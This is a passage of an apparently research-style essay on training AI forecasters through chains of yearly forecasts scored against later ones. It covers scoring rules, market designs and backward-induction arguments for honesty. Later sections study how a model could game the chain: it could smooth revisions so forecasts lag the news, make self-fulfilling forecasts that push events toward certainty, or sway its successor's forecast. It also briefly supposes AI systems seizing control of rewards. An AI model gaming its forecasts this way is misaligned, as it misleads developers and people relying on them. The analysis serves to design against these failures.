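Suppose a court will rule on the practice in 2027. There is a 0.4 chance that it rules against the practice, in which case next December's forecast will be 0.9, and a 0.6 chance that it rules the other way, in which case the forecast will be 0.2. If those later forecasts are correct, today's probability of a "wrong" vote is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

The table gives the expected result of each of four possible reports. The last row describes a market, or any yes-or-no question, about whether Q will be above one half. Lower is better in every row except the log score, where higher is better.

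| What the developer uses | Report 0.20 | Report 0.40 | Report 0.48 | Report 0.90 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error against Q | 0.196 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.294 | 0.48 |
| Log score with Q as a fractional label | −0.889 | −0.705 | −0.692 | −1.248 | 0.48 |
| Absolute error against Q | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.420 | 0.20 |
| Brier score on "Will Q be above 0.5?" | 0.280 | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.490 | 0.40 |

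Absolute error is the distance between p and Q. Starting from a report of 0.20, moving up by 0.01 raises the error by 0.01 with probability 0.6 and lowers it by 0.01 with probability 0.4, so the model should stay at 0.20. The same reasoning always leads to the median, the value that Q is as likely to fall below as above. The median doesn't depend on the size of the possible jump to 0.9, but the probability of the vote does.

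The honest answer to the threshold question is 0.40, the chance of a ruling against the practice. It would be the same whether the two later forecasts were 0.51 and 0.49 or 1 and 0, although the probability of a "wrong" vote would be 0.498 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

A model told only to "predict next year's forecast" could justify answering either 0.48 or 0.20. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that anyone who asks for a single number must either announce the scoring formula beforehand or name the statistic they want, such as the mean, and use a formula that suits it. For a link, this means asking for the mean and scoring with squared error or the log score.

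Reversing the order of two distributions in the code can also change the statistic. The log score is equivalent to a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on which comes first. The best report is 0.48 when the later forecast comes first. Putting the model's own report first changes it to 0.51, which comes from averaging log-odds, the logarithms of Q/(1 − Q). The three-point error is small here, but it would recur at every link.

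The same report gets the best expected score under both squared error and the log score, but the two rules can rank imperfect reports differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.79 and 0.60. The 0.79 report does better under squared error, while the 0.60 report does very slightly better under the log score. The choice of rule matters more when the later forecaster is biased.

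### Medians and thresholds over several links

The best report under absolute error was 0.20 on the assumption that next year's forecaster would report honest probabilities. That forecaster wouldn't do so if the whole chain used absolute error. The last forecast is scored against a vote of 0 or 1, so the report with the lowest expected error is 0 when the probability is below one half and 1 when it is above. If the court ruled just before the last forecast, the honest 0.9 and 0.2 would become 1 and 0, and the best forecast before the ruling would fall from 0.20 to 0.

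The loss can be much larger. Suppose the panel will vote "wrong" if a scandal breaks before the vote and "not wrong" otherwise. The chance of a scandal is 10% in each of the ten years. In December 2026, the probability of a "wrong" vote is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, and it falls with each year without a scandal. The table shows what each chain would report if no scandal has broken.

| December of | Squared error or log score | Absolute error | "Will the next market lean towards 'wrong'?" |
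|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65% | 0% | 10% |
| 2029 | 52% | 0% | 10% |
| 2032 | 34% | 0% | 10% |
| 2035 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The last column applies Mann's ladder of yearly markets to the panel. The 2035 market pays out on the vote and trades at 10%. The 2034 market pays out if the 2035 market leans towards "wrong", which will happen only if a scandal breaks in 2035, so it also trades at 10%. The same argument applies to every earlier market. Even if everybody in the 2026 market is rational and well informed, its price will be 10% when the panel is more likely than not to vote "wrong", because the price reflects only the chance of a scandal in the coming year and leaves out the other nine years.

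A reader's comment under *Iterative Prediction Markets* illustrates the objection with a die. If the final question is whether the first roll in 2030 will be a six, the last market should trade at about 17%. Everybody knows in advance that this is below one half, so all the earlier markets should trade near zero, and the ladder then provides no information about the die.

The commenter also considers a second reading of Mann's proposal, in which each market pays out the next market's price instead of a yes or no. If next year's price is 70%, the payout is 70 cents. A trader who cares only about average profit will therefore pay the expected price, and the chain of markets passes the mean along. But the commenter objects that the price of a near-certain "no" would then start at about 90% and climb each year to 100%, which is the problem Mann set out to solve. Traders want interest on money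 they tie up for a year, so each market would trade a little below the one after it, and the discounts would compound. Paying a full dollar for whichever answer the next market leans toward avoids the compounding, because a near-certain "no" pays in full every year. The commenter sees no real solution to the discounting and suggests only ways to reduce it, such as pricing the 2030 market in play-money futures dated 2030. A model in training has no money tied up, so a developer can use the mean without this discount.

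### What a chain can carry exactly

For a yes-or-no vote, one probability describes the whole distribution of outcomes. If the developer asks instead for the share of members who will vote "wrong", one probability is not enough, and people often summarize the forecast with a median or a range.

Medians of the share can't be chained either, even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose the median forecast of the share will be 70% if the court rules against the practice, which has a chance of 0.4, and 40% if it rules in favour, which has a chance of 0.6. If each ruling leaves no doubt about the share, today's median is 40%. But suppose a ruling in favour leaves a 60% chance of a 40% share and a 40% chance of a 65% share, so that the median after that ruling is still 40%. Today's probabilities are then 0.36 for a share of 40%, 0.24 for 65% and 0.40 for 70%, which makes today's median 65%. The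 possible later medians and their chances are the same in both cases, so they don't determine today's median.

Means don't have this problem. In the second case, the mean share after the favourable ruling is 50% instead of 40%. Today's mean is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%, which is also the mean of the full distribution.

Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study the general problem for programs that learn the whole distribution of future reward. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if a single formula, the same for every problem, gives their present values from the next reward, the discount rate and the values of the same statistics in the possible next situations. The mean is Bellman closed. So is the mean together with the average square, and so on up to any power. Among finite sets of statistics that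 are averages of some function of the total reward, these are essentially the only ones. Quantiles, which include the median and the ends of a 90% range, are not Bellman closed, and their counterexample works for any fixed number of evenly spaced quantiles.

The panel chain is simpler than their setting because nothing adds to the outcome along the way and a later verdict is not discounted. Today's distribution of the verdict is therefore a weighted average of the possible next distributions, and the same is exactly true of any probability about the verdict. This lets the developer chain the probability that more than half the members will vote "wrong", which sets a threshold on the verdict, whereas Mann's ladder sets the threshold on the next forecast.

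The whole distribution therefore also passes through exactly. A panel of 101 members can give only 102 possible counts, so the developer could ask for a probability for each count, or for a few ranges of counts, and read off a median at the end. *LLM eBay* (2026), which proposes a marketplace for fine-tuned language models, proves that a version of the quadratic score works for such lists of probabilities. If the model reports a list **p** and the target is a list **q**, the score is 2 **p** · **q** − ‖**p**‖², where **p** · **q** is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖**p**‖² is the sum of the squared entries of **p**. The expected score falls short of its maximum by the squared distance between **p** and the average of **q**, so reporting that average is best. As with a single number, the average is the honest answer only if the target is unbiased.

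*Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that for outcomes that can take any value, no finite set of additional statistics makes a quantile Bellman closed. The paper also identifies a problem for chains, where each link reveals only one of the situations that might have followed. A single later mean is a fair target for the earlier mean because it is right on average, but a single later median isn't a fair target for the earlier median, and the paper shows that no way of combining several sampled medians produces one. The highest possible share can be calculated from all the branches, but it can't be estimated without bias from a sample of them.

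Quantiles may still be a good enough approximation. Rowland and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in proportion to the number of quantiles the learner keeps. But their bound on the error has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, where γ is the discount rate, so it gives no guarantee for the panel chain, where γ = 1.

They also describe a mistake that a developer could easily repeat. Their algorithm learned expectiles, which are related to the mean as quantiles are to the median. In one version, it treated the later expectiles as if they were possible outcomes and updated the earlier ones towards them. The learned distribution soon collapsed to a single value, and the error grew with the distance from the goal. The error stayed much lower when the algorithm first constructed a full distribution with the later expectiles and updated towards that. Someone who collects ranges for the vote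 share should likewise turn next year's range into a distribution before scoring this year's against it.

### Asking for the distribution of the next forecast

Before the court's ruling, the honest forecast is 0.48, and it would also be 0.48 if nothing were going to happen in 2027. To tell these cases apart, a developer can ask the model for both its forecast of the vote and the distribution of Q, which here is 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 with probability 0.6.

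The distribution shows how much the developer can expect to learn by waiting. If the developer had to act now on a forecast of 0.48, the forecast's expected Brier score against the vote would be 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25. After the ruling, the expected score would be 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.16, or about 0.13. The improvement of 0.12 is exactly the variance of Q, so waiting a year would not improve the expected score if no news were coming.

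Mann's question becomes useful again if the developer asks it at every threshold instead of only at one half. The probability that Q exceeds a threshold is 1 for thresholds below 0.2, 0.4 for those between 0.2 and 0.9, and 0 above that. Asking at one threshold gives only a single point on this curve. The area under the whole curve is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is the mean of Q and therefore the forecast of the vote.

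The developer can score the whole curve by adding up the Brier scores at all thresholds, which gives a proper scoring rule called the continuous ranked probability score. The correct two-part distribution has an expected penalty of 0.168. A forecast that put all its probability on Q = 0.48 would have an expected penalty of 0.336, twice as much, even though its mean is exactly right. The developer can therefore reward a model within a year for accounting for a ruling that is due.

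The distribution of Q is harder to interpret than its mean, because it reflects noise in the later forecaster's answers as well as news. A successor that gave erratic answers would widen the distribution without making 2027 any more informative about the vote. If the developer averages several runs to produce Q, most of the remaining spread should come from news. The mean should match the model's direct forecast of the vote, and it is the number to score against next year's forecast as a link in the chain.

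## When honest forecasting is the best strategy along the whole chain

Scoring the 2026 forecast against the 2027 one rewards honesty only if the 2027 forecast will be right on average. But the developer scores the 2027 forecast against the 2028 one, so the same condition applies every year until the panel votes. The standard way to analyze this is backward induction, which starts with the last forecaster and works towards the first.

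### Working back from the vote

Suppose each forecaster wants the best expected score on its own link and cares about nothing else.

1. In December 2035 the target is the vote. The scoring rule is proper, so the forecaster does best by reporting its true probability.
2. In December 2034 the target is the 2035 forecast. The 2034 forecaster can work out that this will be honest. The average of next year's honest forecasts is this year's honest forecast, so honesty is best again.
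3. In December 2033 the forecaster can work out step 2 and reach the same conclusion about itself. Seven more steps lead to December 2026.

Arun makes the argument in terms of mistakes. Suppose the honest forecast in 2034 is 0.60, but the model's forecasts have tended to be ten points too high. The 2034 forecaster might report 0.70 to match its successor. But a ten-point error would add 0.01 to the successor's own expected penalty against the vote, so the successor has a reason to remove it. If it does, reporting 0.70 adds 0.01 to the 2034 forecaster's expected penalty.

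In a footnote, Arun also assumes that the later forecaster is about as good as the earlier one at spotting the mistake. If the 2034 model detects that its successor gives too much weight to online polls, and the successor can't detect this, the successor's 2035 forecast will still contain the mistake. The 2034 model then scores best by predicting that mistaken forecast.

The steps also require that the later forecaster has the earlier one's information, and that neither can gain by accepting a worse score on one link to get a better one on another. Each forecaster must also believe that the developer will carry out the scoring.

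The hardest assumption to meet may be that every forecaster expects all the others to reason in this way. The 2034 forecaster needs a belief about only one successor, but the 2026 forecaster needs a belief about what the 2027 forecaster will believe about the 2028 forecaster, and so on for nine levels. Suppose the honest forecast is 0.80, no news is expected, and each forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the next one will ignore the rules and say 0.50. The best report is then 0.785 in 2034 and 0.69 in 2026, even if every forecaster would in fact have followed the rules.

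Experiments with human traders give some reason for caution. In the laboratory stock markets of *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, prices converged to the value given by backward induction from the dividends in sessions where some investors held their shares to maturity and collected those dividends. Prices lost their connection to the dividends in sessions where investors left early and received the share price instead. In *Speculation and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets*, Hirota, Huber and colleagues found that when only speculators were present, mispricing grew with the number of transfers left before maturity. Prices also rose or fell with the supply of money, which has no counterpart in a scored forecast, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the finding does suggest that a chain of ten links is harder to reason through than a chain of two.

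### Why the chain needs the anchor

Suppose the developer cancels the panel and ends the chain with the 2035 forecast. Nine links remain, each comparing one forecast with another. If every forecaster says 0.50 every year, all nine penalties are zero, the lowest possible.

Honest forecasters can't match the constant report's score, because news moves their forecasts. If they start at 0.60 and the news arrives evenly, each link has an expected penalty of about 0.024, or 0.22 over the nine links. The constant report is also an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing strategy alone. If next year's forecaster will report 0.50 whatever happens, an honest report of 0.70 this year incurs a penalty of 0.04.

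Under the log score, forecasters also gain by agreeing on an extreme forecast. If they all say 0.60, each scores −0.67, but if they all say 1, each scores 0, which is the best possible score.

Earlier forecasters do best by predicting the 2035 forecaster's number, whether that number is a constant or chosen by some other rule. If the 2035 forecaster reported the probability of a cold winter, all the earlier ones would do best by forecasting the weather too. Honest forecasts of the vote are also an equilibrium, provided the last forecaster chooses to be honest, but nothing in the scoring favours them over the other equilibria. Arun therefore calls a final reward based on the actual outcome essential.

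With the anchor in place, the agreement on 0.50 breaks down, starting with the last forecaster. A 2035 forecaster that believes the probability is 0.80 would add 0.09 to its expected penalty by reporting 0.50, so it reports 0.80. The 2034 forecaster foresees this and adjusts its own report, and so on back to 2026. One scored vote is therefore enough to determine all ten forecasts, as long as the other assumptions hold.

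### A panel that may not meet

The incentive to forecast honestly is weaker if the panel may never vote. Let m be the probability that it meets, and suppose the developer gives the 2035 forecast no score if it doesn't. Reporting a forecast that differs by d from the honest conditional forecast then worsens the expected score by m × d². Honesty is still the best strategy for any m above zero, but a ten-point difference worsens the expected score by only 0.002 if m is 20%, compared with 0.01 if the panel is certain to meet.

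This matters when something else competes with the score. Suppose the model has a slight liking for high numbers, worth 0.02 times its report. If q is its honest forecast, it chooses the report p that maximizes

0.02p − m(p − q)²,

which gives p = q + 0.01/m. The report is one point too high if the panel is certain to meet, five points too high at a 20% chance and twenty points too high at 5%. Earlier forecasters who foresee the shift have a reason to include it, even though the developer is certain to score their own links.

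The developer could compensate by multiplying the final penalty by 1/m. But if m is 5%, a single vote would count twenty times as much as usual in training. The correction also works only if the model and the developer agree about m.

Adding "no verdict" as a third outcome guarantees that the 2035 forecast gets a score, but it doesn't restore the incentive to divide the remaining probability correctly between "wrong" and "not wrong". The table gives the expected loss in score from dividing it 70:30 when the honest division is 60:40.

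| Chance that the panel meets | Brier score, given only after a vote | Brier score, three outcomes | Log score, three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0226 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0113 |
| 20% | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0045 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.0011 |

With three outcomes and a 20% chance that the panel meets, a ten-point error in the probability of each verdict given a meeting changes each verdict's overall probability by only two points. Because the Brier score squares errors, its incentive to forecast the verdict honestly shrinks with the square of the chance of a meeting, here to a twenty-fifth, while the log score's incentive shrinks only in proportion to that chance, here to a fifth. This affects every link, because every forecast in the chain divides the chance of a meeting between the two verdicts. A developer who doubts that the panel will meet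 therefore has a good reason to prefer the log score.

### Whether the forecaster believes the promise

A forecaster responds to the scoring it expects, even if the developer intends to score it differently. Suppose its honest forecast is 0.70, but it sees a 20% chance that the developer will skip the comparison with a later forecast and instead reward answers for looking decisive, with the highest reward at 0.95. If both rewards use squared error, the report with the highest expected reward is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75.

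If the alternative is no reward, 0.70 is still the best forecast, but the incentive to give it is weaker. This fits Arun's remark that the method might work almost as well if the model believes it will receive the reward only some of the time. A developer could announce that it will score a random fifth of the links, provided it doesn't reward the others by some other standard.

Arun expects credibility to be a serious problem for careless developers and recommends building a record of keeping commitments to models. Such a record would have other uses, such as making deals with models whose aims conflict with the developer's. Developers could easily start one by running short chains on questions that resolve within weeks.

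A promise about 2036 is harder to believe, because somebody has to hold the vote and apply the score, and by then the developer may have changed owners or abandoned the project. Arun also considers what happens if AI systems have seized control of the rewards. A last forecaster that expects this will give whatever answer those systems would reward, and by the backward argument, so will every earlier forecaster in the chain. He suggests using the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any such takeover. For questions about the takeover itself, he suggests forecasting an earlier warning sign that people can still measure, such as safety controls beginning to fail.

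### Markets that settle without an outcome

The self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues is designed to make honesty an equilibrium without an anchor. Forecasters arrive one at a time, each with some private evidence. Each forecaster sees all earlier reports and then gives a probability once. After every report, the market ends with probability α, and the last report becomes the reference for the payments.

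Let q<sub>t</sub> be a forecaster's report, q<sub>t−1</sub> the report before it and r the last report. For a yes-or-no question the payment is the log score against r, less the previous report's score:

r ln(q<sub>t</sub>/q<sub>t−1</sub>) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q<sub>t</sub>)/(1 − q<sub>t−1</sub>)].

A forecaster who moves the market from 0.60 to 0.70 earns 0.066 if the last report is 0.80 and loses 0.067 if it is 0.50.

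The last k forecasters get a flat fee, because a forecaster too close to the end could profit from a false report that shifts the reference forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example that uses the log score without subtracting the previous report's score. A market starts at 0.50, and the first forecaster's evidence will lead to a belief of either 0.49 or 0.99. The second forecaster has almost no evidence of its own. If the first believes 0.49 and reports it, the second stays close to 0.49 and the first scores −0.693. If the first reports 0.99 instead, the second believes it and reports about 0.99, so the first scores −0.055. If later forecasters had enough independent evidence, a false first report would have little effect on the last report.

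The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The forecasters are rational and care only about their average payment, and all of them know this about one another.
- They start from the same prior probabilities, and this too is common knowledge.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different beliefs, so that a forecaster's report reveals its evidence.
- The pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the true answer is given.
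- Every forecaster's evidence is informative to at least some minimum degree, and none of it is close to conclusive.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and with k large enough, honest reporting is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This means that each forecaster believes the earlier reports were honest, updates correctly on them, and would do strictly worse by being the only one to misreport. If the organiser doesn't know how finely the forecasters' evidence varies, a forecaster may gain a little by misreporting, but no more than a limit the organiser chooses.

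The required k can be large. Suppose every forecaster's evidence is as strong as the earlier poll, which had an 80% chance of finding a majority before a "wrong" vote and a 30% chance otherwise. The formula then guarantees strict honesty for any forecaster with at least 12 successors. An organiser who wanted about 20 scored forecasters would set α to 1/32, and each participant would have a 32% chance of getting only the flat fee. In a chain of ten yearly forecasts, nobody has 12 successors. Monthly forecasts would be numerous enough, but a month brings weaker evidence than a year, which raises k.

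Uninformative equilibria remain. If everyone expects everyone else to repeat the same number, repeating it is the best response. The logarithms are then zero, so nobody except possibly the first forecaster earns anything from the scoring. A forecaster who honestly moves an honest market from 0.60 to 0.70 expects to earn about 0.022. Agreeing on a constant therefore pays less than honest updating here, although it pays more in a chain without an anchor. In another equilibrium, everyone swaps "yes" and "no" and receives the same payments as under honesty. Srinivasan and colleagues consider that much coordination extremely unlikely.

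The forecasters needn't be a year apart, which is the market's most useful feature when the panel may never meet. A developer could run the whole market on the 2036 vote in a single week of 2026. The market could instead pay each forecaster by scoring their report against the one k places later. That would be closer to a chain, but it would remove the limit on what the organiser may have to pay. If k is even, there is also an equilibrium in which reports alternate between 0 and 1 and the payments are infinite. Keeping the last report as everyone's reference avoids this.

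The market still can't replace the vote. Twenty runs of one model that read the same news have little independent evidence, and paying them by this formula doesn't supply any. If all the forecasters start with the same wrong idea of how citizens' panels behave, each can report its belief honestly and be paid well for it. The market can get forecasters to reveal their beliefs, but training a model also requires detecting when its beliefs are wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues call experimental tests the most important next step.

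The paper also mentions a variant in which the last k participants are people the organiser already trusts. Honest forecasting by the earlier participants then follows by backward induction from the trusted participants' reports. For the panel chain, the developer could name a dozen such people in 2026 to make the final forecasts if the vote is cancelled. Their forecasts would replace the vote as the chain's anchor, which would then be only as good as their judgment.

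### Rewarding a forecast of what one will learn

Scoring a forecaster's distribution for next year's forecast is one way to find out how much they expect to learn. In *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, Chambers and Lambert (2021) study how to do this when one person makes both forecasts and cares about both payments. Under their protocols, that person does best only by honestly reporting their present belief, the information they expect to receive, and their later belief.

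An earlier working version, Chambers and Lambert (2018), explains why ordinary scoring rules fail here. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.48 in 2026, and after a court ruling its honest forecast in 2027 is 0.90. If it reports 0.89 instead, its expected Brier score against the vote worsens by only 0.0001, while its penalty on the 2026 link falls by 0.0083, from 0.1764 to 0.1681. Ordinary scoring rules work if somebody else makes the 2027 forecast and the 2026 forecaster can't influence it.

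Chambers and Lambert make the payments depend on the reports and the actual outcome, and use choices to reveal what a person expects to learn. For example, suppose two people each see a 50% chance of passing a test. One expects to learn nothing about the result from taking it, and the other expects to know for certain. Both can take $6 now, or wait until after the test and choose between $10 if they passed and $10 if they failed. Waiting is worth $5 to the first person and $10 to the second, so only the first should take the $6.

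Applied to the panel, the general procedure would begin in 2026, when the forecaster announces a distribution for P, the probability it will give in 2027 that the panel votes "wrong". The developer then draws two numbers, A and B, at random between 0 and 1. If A is at least the average of max(B, P) under the announced distribution, the forecaster receives A and the exercise ends. Otherwise, in 2027 the forecaster chooses between receiving B for certain and receiving 1 if the panel votes "wrong".

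Suppose the forecaster expects P to be 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 with probability 0.6, and the developer draws B = 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. For a forecaster who expects P to stay at 0.48, waiting is worth 0.50. If A is 0.60, the first forecaster should wait and the second should take the money. If a forecaster reports a false distribution, the developer will make the wrong choice for some values of A and B. Nobody knows those values in advance, so honesty is strictly best.

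More dates make this harder. With two intermediate dates, the obvious extension can't distinguish some beliefs, so Chambers and Lambert use a richer set of choices. The panel chain has nine intermediate dates, and Chambers and Lambert prove that suitable protocols exist for any number of periods. A supplement to the 2021 paper uses choices with random deadlines to allow for infinitely many periods.

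All of these protocols still need the vote. Chambers and Lambert show that the developer could pay in three instalments, one when the forecaster announces the distribution, one at the later forecast and one after the outcome. But the first instalment depends only on the announcement. A forecaster that cared only about that instalment would announce that next year's probability is certain to be zero, because this earns the most whatever it believes. The method could help a developer study forecasts on questions that resolve soon, but it gives a short-sighted model no reason to be honest about 2036.

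### Whether an ordinary market already does this

A series of yearly markets seems to add nothing because a liquid market already rewards people for predicting later prices, and this objection applies to the panel too. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if the panel votes "wrong" and costs 50 cents today. If many traders expect it to cost 70 cents next December, their buying raises the price today.

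The argument requires a buyer next December who will pay a price that reflects the trader's information, not just any buyer. Dow and Gorton (1993), in *Arbitrage Chains*, model traders who have private information about a distant event but must leave the market before it happens. Such a trader will buy on good news only if another informed trader is likely to push up the price in time. Suppose a trader rightly believes that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 70, but the price will rise to 70 only if another trader with the same information arrives within the year. If trading costs 3 cents, buying is worthwhile only when the chance of such an arrival is above 15%. In the model, informed traders don't act until the event is close enough, so the price is inefficient before then. Even a market with plenty of buyers and sellers can therefore have a poor price for a vote ten years away.

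Splitting the question into yearly markets doesn't solve this when few people trade, because next year's price may be poor too, and ten markets would divide the same few traders. The organiser could instead keep a single question open and pay people whenever the later crowd forecast agrees with their earlier one. This avoids dividing the traders, but the payments still depend on a later crowd forecast that may be no better.

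A developer that trains a model can decide in advance to run a successor every December, so it doesn't have to wait for informed traders. But the backward argument also works only if the successor's forecast is good enough to expose the mistakes in the earlier one.

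## How forecasters can gain by distorting the chain

The backward argument for honesty assumes that the ten December forecasts come from ten forecasters, each of which tries to improve only its score on its own link. In practice, a developer would probably use one model, or a line of closely related ones, and might train it on its total score for the chain. People would probably read the forecasts too. Either gives a model ways to improve its score without forecasting the vote any better.

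### Spreading out a revision

In a chain with two forecasts and a vote, a model might first forecast 0.5 and then learn for certain how the panel will vote. If it honestly moves to 1 or 0, its squared error is 0.25 on the first link and zero on the second. If it reports 0.75 or 0.25 instead, its squared error is 0.0625 on each link, or 0.125 in total. Two small steps add up to less squared error than one big step over the same distance, so a model penalized for both links does better by reporting only half of what it has learned.

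A standard example in reinforcement learning, known as the A-split, has the same numbers. Every episode begins in state A and moves with equal probability to B, which always ends in a reward of 1, or to C, which always ends in 0. The correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A program that minimizes the average squared difference between one estimate and the next settles on 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. That average is 1/16 with those values and 1/8 with the correct ones. The program can assign any value to each state, but it goes wrong because it can shrink a difference by moving the later estimate towards the earlier one. Ordinary TD learning holds the later estimate fixed and finds the correct values.

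A longer chain leaves more room for this. Moving a forecast by d in n equal steps costs n × (d/n)², or d²/n, so ten steps cost a tenth as much as one. Let F be the honest forecast this year, p<sub>old</sub> the model's report last year, and k the number of links that remain after this year's report. The report that minimizes the expected total penalty is

p = (k p<sub>old</sub> + F)/(k + 1).

The model's 2026 forecast is honest because it has no earlier report to match. In December 2027 nine links remain, so the model moves only a tenth of the way from its previous report to its honest forecast. If news raises its honest forecast from 0.60 to 0.80, it reports 0.62. In December 2035 one link remains, and it moves half of the way. If the news arrives evenly over the ten links, the expected total penalty is 0.07, compared with 0.24 for honest forecasts. A developer who judged models by their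 total penalty would pick the model that smooths its forecasts, even though those forecasts would lag the news by years.

Smoothing produces predictable revisions, which are a sign of error because an honest forecast already includes every change its maker can foresee. If the model learns in 2027 that the panel will certainly vote "wrong", it will report 0.55 that year, 0.60 the next and 0.65 the year after. Anyone who knew the news could foresee the later rises.

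Short-sighted models have an even stronger incentive to smooth their forecasts. In December 2027, the reward for the 2026 forecast arrives as soon as the model gives its new forecast, while the reward for the new forecast is a year away. A model that collects both rewards and gives most weight to the immediate one will repeat last year's forecast. This is a problem for recursive forecasting, which is meant for short-sighted models.

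The simplest remedy is to use each comparison to reward only the earlier forecast. In Arun's election example, the September comparison trains only the model that answered in August. The September model then has no incentive to agree with the August answer, provided its goals don't include its predecessor's score.

Another remedy is to score every forecast against the vote. In the two-forecast example, the honest model's penalty is 0.25 for its opening forecast and zero for its second. The smoothing model gets the same penalty for its opening forecast but 0.0625 for its second, so smoothing now only worsens its score. But then no forecast can be scored until 2036, and the chain was meant to avoid that delay.

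One could also try to penalize only the predictable part of a revision, by squaring the average change instead of averaging the squared changes. In the A-split, the honest changes from A are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero, so an honest forecaster would receive no penalty on that step. But an unbiased estimate of the squared average requires multiplying the changes from two independent samples of the next step. A developer can get a second sample in a simulation by rewinding it and replaying the step, but real forecasts provide only one, because 2027 will happen only once.

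### Forecasts that change the vote

Scoring each forecast on its own link doesn't help when the forecast affects the number it is scored against. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study such forecasts, which they call performative, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They write f(p) for the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced p. An announcement is honest if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it, and it is then called a fixed point.

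Their example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, have expected Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason under this score to prefer a safe bank to a failing one. The forecaster scores best, however, by announcing a run with 100% certainty. That forecast makes a run happen with probability 94.6%, so it exaggerates the risk, but its expected penalty is 0.054.

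A forecast of the panel's vote could have a milder effect of the same kind. The members may not see the model's forecasts during their six weekends, but newspapers will have been reporting those forecasts for ten years. In the simplest model that Oesterheld and colleagues simulate, the effect is linear. If announcing 0.60 would leave the probability at 0.60, then announcing p makes it 0.60 + λ(p − 0.60), where λ measures the forecast's influence. The table gives the report with the best expected Brier score for two such starting points.

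| Influence λ | Best report, starting from 0.60 | Resulting probability | Best report, starting from 0.80 | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The model exaggerates because near-certain events are easier to score well on. An honest forecast q has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.24 at 0.60 and 0.16 at 0.80, so the model can gain by pushing the vote towards certainty even though its report becomes less accurate. A developer might tolerate the small distortion at an influence of 0.1, but at 0.3 the report can be as much as 15 percentage points off.

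Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are situations in which the best report isn't honest, even when there is exactly one honest report and people only partly follow the forecast. They also prove that if the reaction f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best report is almost never honest, except possibly at the extremes of 0 and 1.

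Arun gives a case with higher stakes. Several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules over the next six months. The system forecasts that most will speed up. Each company concludes that if it alone slowed down, it would lose influence without making anyone safer, so each speeds up. The forecast gets an excellent score, but a forecast that most would stay cautious might also have come true.

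### Forecasts that change the next forecast

On each of the nine links before the vote, a model needs to sway only the next forecaster, which may read the model's report. Suppose the next forecaster moves a fraction w of the way from its own view towards that report. Under squared error, this multiplies the earlier model's penalty by (1 − w)², whatever it reported, so the honest report still has the lowest expected penalty. But if w is one half, a ten-point error adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty instead of 0.01, so any competing motive, such as a liking for high numbers, will shift the report four times as far.

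The log score gives forecasters more reason to distort here, because it rewards agreement on extreme numbers. If the honest forecast is 0.60 and the next forecaster moves a fifth of the way towards the report it reads, a report of 0.63 scores best on average. This is a reason to use squared error on the links before the vote, but it has to be weighed against the log score's advantage when the panel may never meet.

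Both calculations assume that every report gets the same weight. If confident or polished reports get more, forecasters can gain by exaggerating under squared error too, because a more persuasive report moves the target it is scored against closer to itself. The developer would then be rewarding much the same polish that made Requiem's three-month election forecast useless.

In a market that pays out next year's price, traders can use a cruder method and move that price themselves. A trader with 10,000 contracts, each worth a cent for every percentage point of that price, gains $1,000 if it rises by ten points. If next year's market is so thin that the trader can push the price up by ten points while losing only $300 on the trades, the trader makes $700 overall. This doesn't work in a market that pays out on the panel's vote, unless the trader can influence the panel.

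It is less clear that a model would learn to do any of this, since developers don't deliberately train models on the effects of their predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways it could happen anyway. A model might search possible answers, including ones that change the outcome, for the one with the highest expected score. A model trained only on past events might infer, once people use it, that it can now affect what it predicts. Selection could also produce this behavior without any such reasoning. If a developer tries twenty models in 2027 and keeps the one whose forecasts best match those made in 2028, that model may be the one whose forecasts people read and followed.

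### Reducing the influence

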